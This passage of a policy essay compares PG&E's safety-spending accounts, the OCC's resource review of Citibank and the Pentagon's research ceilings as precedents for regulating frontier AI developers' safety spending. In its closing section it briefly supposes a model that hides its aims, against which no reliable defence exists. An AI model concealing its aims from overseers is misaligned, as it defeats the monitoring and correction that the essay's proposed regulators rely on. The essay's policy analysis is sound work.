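A one-way account removes the utility's reward for neglecting safety work, but also for finding a cheaper way to do it. The utility gains nothing by spending less than $100 million and loses money by spending more, so it tends to spend exactly the approved amount. If engineers discover a dangerous pipe halfway through the year, the utility may have to postpone other work to repair it. A two-way account solves that problem, but the commission then has to check whether the extra work was necessary.

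The commission can't tell from any of these accounts whether the work was good. A utility that spends the full $100 million on the pipes that are easiest to reach will have no money to return and no spending gap to explain.

The commission can also make shareholders pay for safety work. In 2015 it penalised PG&E $1.6 billion over the San Bruno explosion. This included $850 million that the company had to spend on pipeline safety without charging customers, which was 17 times the $50 million in Overland's 2013 audit. But the penalty came almost five years after the explosion.

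The commission has power over PG&E's safety spending because it decides which costs PG&E can recover from its customers. No regulator sets the prices of frontier developers' products, such as Claude or ChatGPT. If a government told one developer to add a safety charge to its prices, customers could move to a competitor that didn't have one. PG&E can recover the cost of approved safety work because its customers can't switch.

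A government could still copy the one-way account without controlling prices. A law could set a minimum safety budget and require developers to give any shortfall to outside safety researchers, so that underspending wouldn't raise their profits. Developers could still hide a shortfall by relabeling other work as safety work. Overland had a legal definition of the pipes, budgets approved by a commission and a decade of accounts, but experts still disagreed about whether PG&E had underspent on its biggest pipes.

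### Citibank's overdue repairs

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses and supervises national banks in the United States, used a different method on Citibank. It required the bank to show, before paying dividends, that it was giving enough resources to a list of overdue repairs, but it never specified an amount.

In October 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, fined Citibank $400 million and ordered it to fix its risk management, internal controls and data. Earlier that year, the bank had accidentally sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Under the order, the OCC could veto significant acquisitions. It could also restrict the bank's business further or demand changes to its management and board if progress was too slow, according to Reuters' *EXCLUSIVE Citigroup submits multiyear plan to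 address Fed concerns*. By September 2022, about 30,000 people, or 13 percent of the workforce, were working on the improvements.

Citibank still missed milestones, so on 10 July 2024 the OCC amended the order and fined the bank another $75 million (OCC 2024). The Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent company, Citigroup, fined the group $60.6 million the same day, according to Citigroup's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2024). Together the fines were less than 5 percent of what Citigroup spent on the repairs that year.

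The new requirement was potentially more important than the fines. The OCC's *Amendment to the October 7, 2020 Consent Order* set up the following procedure:

1. Within 30 days, the bank had to submit a "Resource Review Plan" that its board had approved. The plan had to describe how the bank would check, before declaring any dividend, that it was giving the repairs enough resources.
2. The OCC's examiner in charge of Citibank could require changes. The bank needed the examiner's written statement that there was no objection to the plan.
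3. Until it got that statement, it had to submit each proposed dividend to the examiner at least 30 days in advance and could not pay without approval.
4. The bank could always pay its parent enough to cover interest on debts, dividends on preferred shares and other fixed obligations.

Citigroup's plan covered money, staff and technology, as well as where the bank was missing its milestones, according to Banking Dive. On the *Citi Second Quarter 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), chief executive Jane Fraser said that if a repair was late or looked likely to be, the bank would work out what extra resources it needed, if any, and tell the OCC more formally than before. The final plan would be confidential, so outsiders can't check how strict it was.

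### How strong was the power over dividends?

The OCC could hold up Citibank's dividends even though it acknowledged that the bank met all its capital and cash requirements. It was using the dividends to get the bank's attention.

This power was limited because it covered payments from Citibank to its parent, not the dividends that Citigroup paid to the public. Citigroup still went ahead with a planned dividend increase, from 53 to 56 cents a share, and $1 billion of share buybacks. A delay also leaves the money inside the bank. Suppose the bank wants to pay its parent $10 billion and $4 billion of that covers fixed obligations. If the examiner holds up the other $6 billion for three months and shareholders could have earned 10 percent a year on it elsewhere, the delay costs them at most $150 million. The bank has good reason to answer the examiner's questions to avoid that loss, but little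 reason to spend another $1 billion on repairs.

Citigroup's spending on the repairs rose only 1 percent in 2024, to $2.9 billion, according to American Banker's *Citi's Fraser defends expenses, long-term investments*. The review was in force for only the second half of that year, and managers said they had already spent more than planned in the first half. In 2025, when the review was in force for most of the year, spending rose to $3.3 billion, according to Bautzer and Anand's *Citi souhaite résoudre rapidement ses contraintes réglementaires aux États-Unis*.

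The review may partly explain the extra $0.4 billion or so that Citigroup spent in 2025. But the bank had other reasons to hurry, including the fines and its wish to have the 2020 order lifted. Nobody outside Citigroup knows what it would have spent without the review.

Fast Company's *Hiding in plain sight* reports that an internal analysis from December 2023 also found a shortage of staff with the right skills in risk, compliance and data. Four people familiar with the work said that when Fraser cut thousands of jobs to simplify the bank, some of those who left had been working on the regulators' demands. Citigroup denied that the layoffs had set the repairs back. A resource review that covers staff as well as money can at least consider whether a company has enough skilled people, which a minimum spending requirement would not do.

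### Why the OCC withdrew the review

The OCC ended the requirement on 11 December 2025, after 17 months, and announced the decision a week later. The OCC's *Order Terminating the Amendment to the Consent Order* (2025) gives only one reason, that the amendment was no longer needed for the bank's safety and soundness and its compliance with the law. The agency generally ends an enforcement action when a bank has complied, when the remaining requirements have become outdated or irrelevant, or when it moves them into a new action (OCC, 2025). The OCC didn't say publicly which of these applied to Citibank.

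Citigroup presented the withdrawal as a sign of progress. *Citi Statement on OCC Removal of Amendment to Consent Order* (2025) described most of the company's repair programmes as finished or nearly finished, and Fraser put the share at over 80 percent in *Citi Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). But analysts told Bautzer and Anand that the government had been relaxing its supervision of banks in general. The OCC may have ended the review because Citibank had improved, because the agency had become more lenient, or for both reasons.

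The original 2020 order was still in force in October 2026. The following month, The Business Times' *Citi underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion after incorrectly recording trades* reported an error at a British trading unit that forced Citigroup to put more capital into the unit. Citigroup said it had fixed the problem that summer and that the unit had always met its minimum requirements. The error shows that a company can spend about $3 billion a year on better controls and still have serious gaps. It doesn't prove that the resource review failed, since the review covered Citibank's response to a particular order.

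The OCC's power came from licensing. It charters Citibank, its examiners can inspect the bank's records, and the bank repeatedly needs its permission. Such a bank seldom fights its supervisor. Citibank agreed to the 2024 amendment and waived its right to challenge it in court.

Frontier developers in the United States and Europe need no licence to operate. The EU can restrict a dangerous model's access to its market, and the US government used export controls to get two of Anthropic's models taken offline, but neither has an examiner whose approval a developer routinely needs. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI resemble bank examiners in some ways, but the companies invited them in.

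Blocking dividends would also achieve little at companies that still raise more money from investors than they pay out. A regulator would have to hold up something else that developers want, such as a larger training run. Suppose a developer's published safety framework promises a monitoring team of 60 people by March, and in June the team has 25. A licensing agency could refuse to approve the next run until the developer showed how it would staff the team. The agency would be enforcing the developer's own commitments, so it wouldn't have to choose a safety budget or decide what counts as safety research. The developer might respond by making fewer commitments, which is already a danger with California's law, or by filling the team with people from safety work that the framework doesn't cover.

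### The Pentagon's research ceilings

The Pentagon had a more detailed system for deciding how much independent research and development it would help pay for and whether that research was any good. Such research consisted of projects that defence contractors chose themselves instead of carrying out under a contract. Contractors treated the cost as overhead and added a share of it to the price of their military work.

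Congress was worried because the government was paying for research it hadn't ordered. In March 1967, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that the Pentagon needed better control over bidding and related technical costs (cited in GAO's *Allowances for Independent Research and Development Costs in Negotiated Contracts*). GAO later found that the aircraft engine maker Pratt & Whitney had put over half of its independent research effort into an engine for airliners, including the Boeing 747 (GAO's *Independent Research and Development Allocations Should Not Absorb Costs of Commercial Development*).

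A 1970 law, in force from January 1971, required the Pentagon to negotiate with its larger contractors in advance. It applied to any company that had received more than $2 million from the Pentagon for independent research and for preparing bids in the previous year. According to GAO, the procedure worked roughly like this:

1. The contractor sent the Pentagon a brochure describing the research it planned to do.
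2. Pentagon specialists evaluated the plan's technical quality.
3. The two sides negotiated a ceiling on the research costs that the contractor could count as overhead.

The research also needed a potential connection to the military. The Pentagon planned to extend the negotiations to its 100 largest contractors and estimated that this would cover more than 85 percent of these costs.

The ceiling limited how much research the government would help pay for, but the contractor could do more at its own expense. Suppose half of a contractor's sales are to the Pentagon, and the ceiling is $80 million. If the contractor spends $80 million on research, the Pentagon pays $40 million of it through higher prices. If the contractor spends $100 million, the Pentagon still pays $40 million, so the contractor pays for all of the extra $20 million. A low ceiling therefore saves public money but discourages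 extra research, even if it would be useful.

### Did the ceilings work?

The evidence is thin. When GAO first reviewed the law, Pentagon officials had already said it was too early to measure its effect. Contractors complained about lower ceilings, extra administrative costs and the technical evaluations, according to a later GAO review. Their complaints suggest that the ceilings limited what they could charge, but don't show whether they did less research or paid for more of it themselves.

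Contractors also found ways to charge other work to research. Later in the 1970s, GAO investigated four aircraft or engine manufacturers and found that some had counted "production support", the technical work of bringing products already in use up to specification, as independent research. The auditors thought the companies should pay for that work themselves, and had difficulty getting the records they needed. This relabelling happened even though the system had technical reviewers, financial auditors and a customer that could refuse to pay.

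A tight ceiling can also lead contractors to relabel costs in the opposite direction. A contractor that has reached its ceiling can charge further research to a particular contract, where the government might pay for all of it. That may be why raising the limits helped reduce misclassified costs, as GAO's *IR&D/B&P Cost Principle Revisions* (1992) found.

Congress decided in 1991 to phase out the ceilings. Military budgets were shrinking after the Cold War, and Congress wanted contractors to keep investing in research, including technology with civilian uses, and to face less paperwork. In September 1992, GAO's *Government Contracting* (1992) warned that the Pentagon's audit agency planned to stop publishing annual figures on the programme, which would leave officials with little assurance that the programme was meeting its goals. The report also doubted that administrative costs would fall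 much. Three months later, GAO warned that research costs might rise sharply and would need close oversight.

The Pentagon ended up knowing less about the research it was helping to pay for. GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* found that nearly 40 percent of the independent research projects that contractors completed in 2018 matched the Pentagon's modernisation priorities, and that most aimed at small improvements. The Pentagon didn't review the projects as part of its strategic planning. No comparable percentage exists for the 1970s or 1980s, so these figures can't show that research was more useful under the ceilings.

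The Pentagon had power over these companies because it was their main customer. A company that made half its sales to the military could hardly refuse to submit a brochure. Frontier AI developers can refuse such requests because the US government buys only a tiny part of what they sell. Anthropic, for example, kept its restrictions on military use despite the Pentagon's demands.

Counting safety research as overhead in government AI contracts would barely affect a developer's budget. If the government bought 2 percent of a developer's output, it would pay 2 cents of each extra dollar the developer spent on safety, compared with 50 cents for the defence contractor in the example. AI companies also sell mostly at market prices, so their contracts may not include an overhead calculation that the government could adjust.

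The Pentagon's technical review is a more useful model. Its specialists judged whether research was worth doing, while California's commission mainly compares sums and completed work, and the OCC looked at whether late repairs had enough resources. An agency such as CAISI could review safety research plans this way and publish its opinion, without paying for anything. It would need enough experts to understand the plans, and developers could ignore the opinion unless it had consequences for them.

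### Which of these positions could a government create?

The US government would have to buy about $40 billion of Anthropic's services a year, half of what the company was earning at the end of October, to become as important to Anthropic as the Pentagon was to the contractor in the example. Controlling prices would be just as drastic, because the government would have to treat several competing companies like gas monopolies. Licensing is more realistic, since Congress could introduce it with one law, and Amodei's November proposal to let an agency block training and internal use is already close to licensing.

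Licensing would give an AI regulator legal powers like the OCC's, but the regulator would lack the OCC's experience. When the OCC told Citibank to fix its data, other banks already had working controls. Nobody has yet built a reliable defence against a model that hides its aims, so an AI examiner would often have to ask for progress without knowing how much staff or compute the work needs. The examiner could make firmer demands about security, monitoring and promised tests, because it is easier to tell when a developer is late with those.

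All three regulators could also check how companies spent their money. A government could require AI developers to make this possible before it licensed any of them. Utilities keep their accounts in standard categories, bank examiners have a legal right to see internal records, and the Pentagon has an agency that audits contractors' costs. Frontier developers have no common categories for safety spending. Standard accounts wouldn't settle every dispute, as the disagreement over PG&E's pipes shows, but without them an AI regulator couldn't tell if $50 million was missing.
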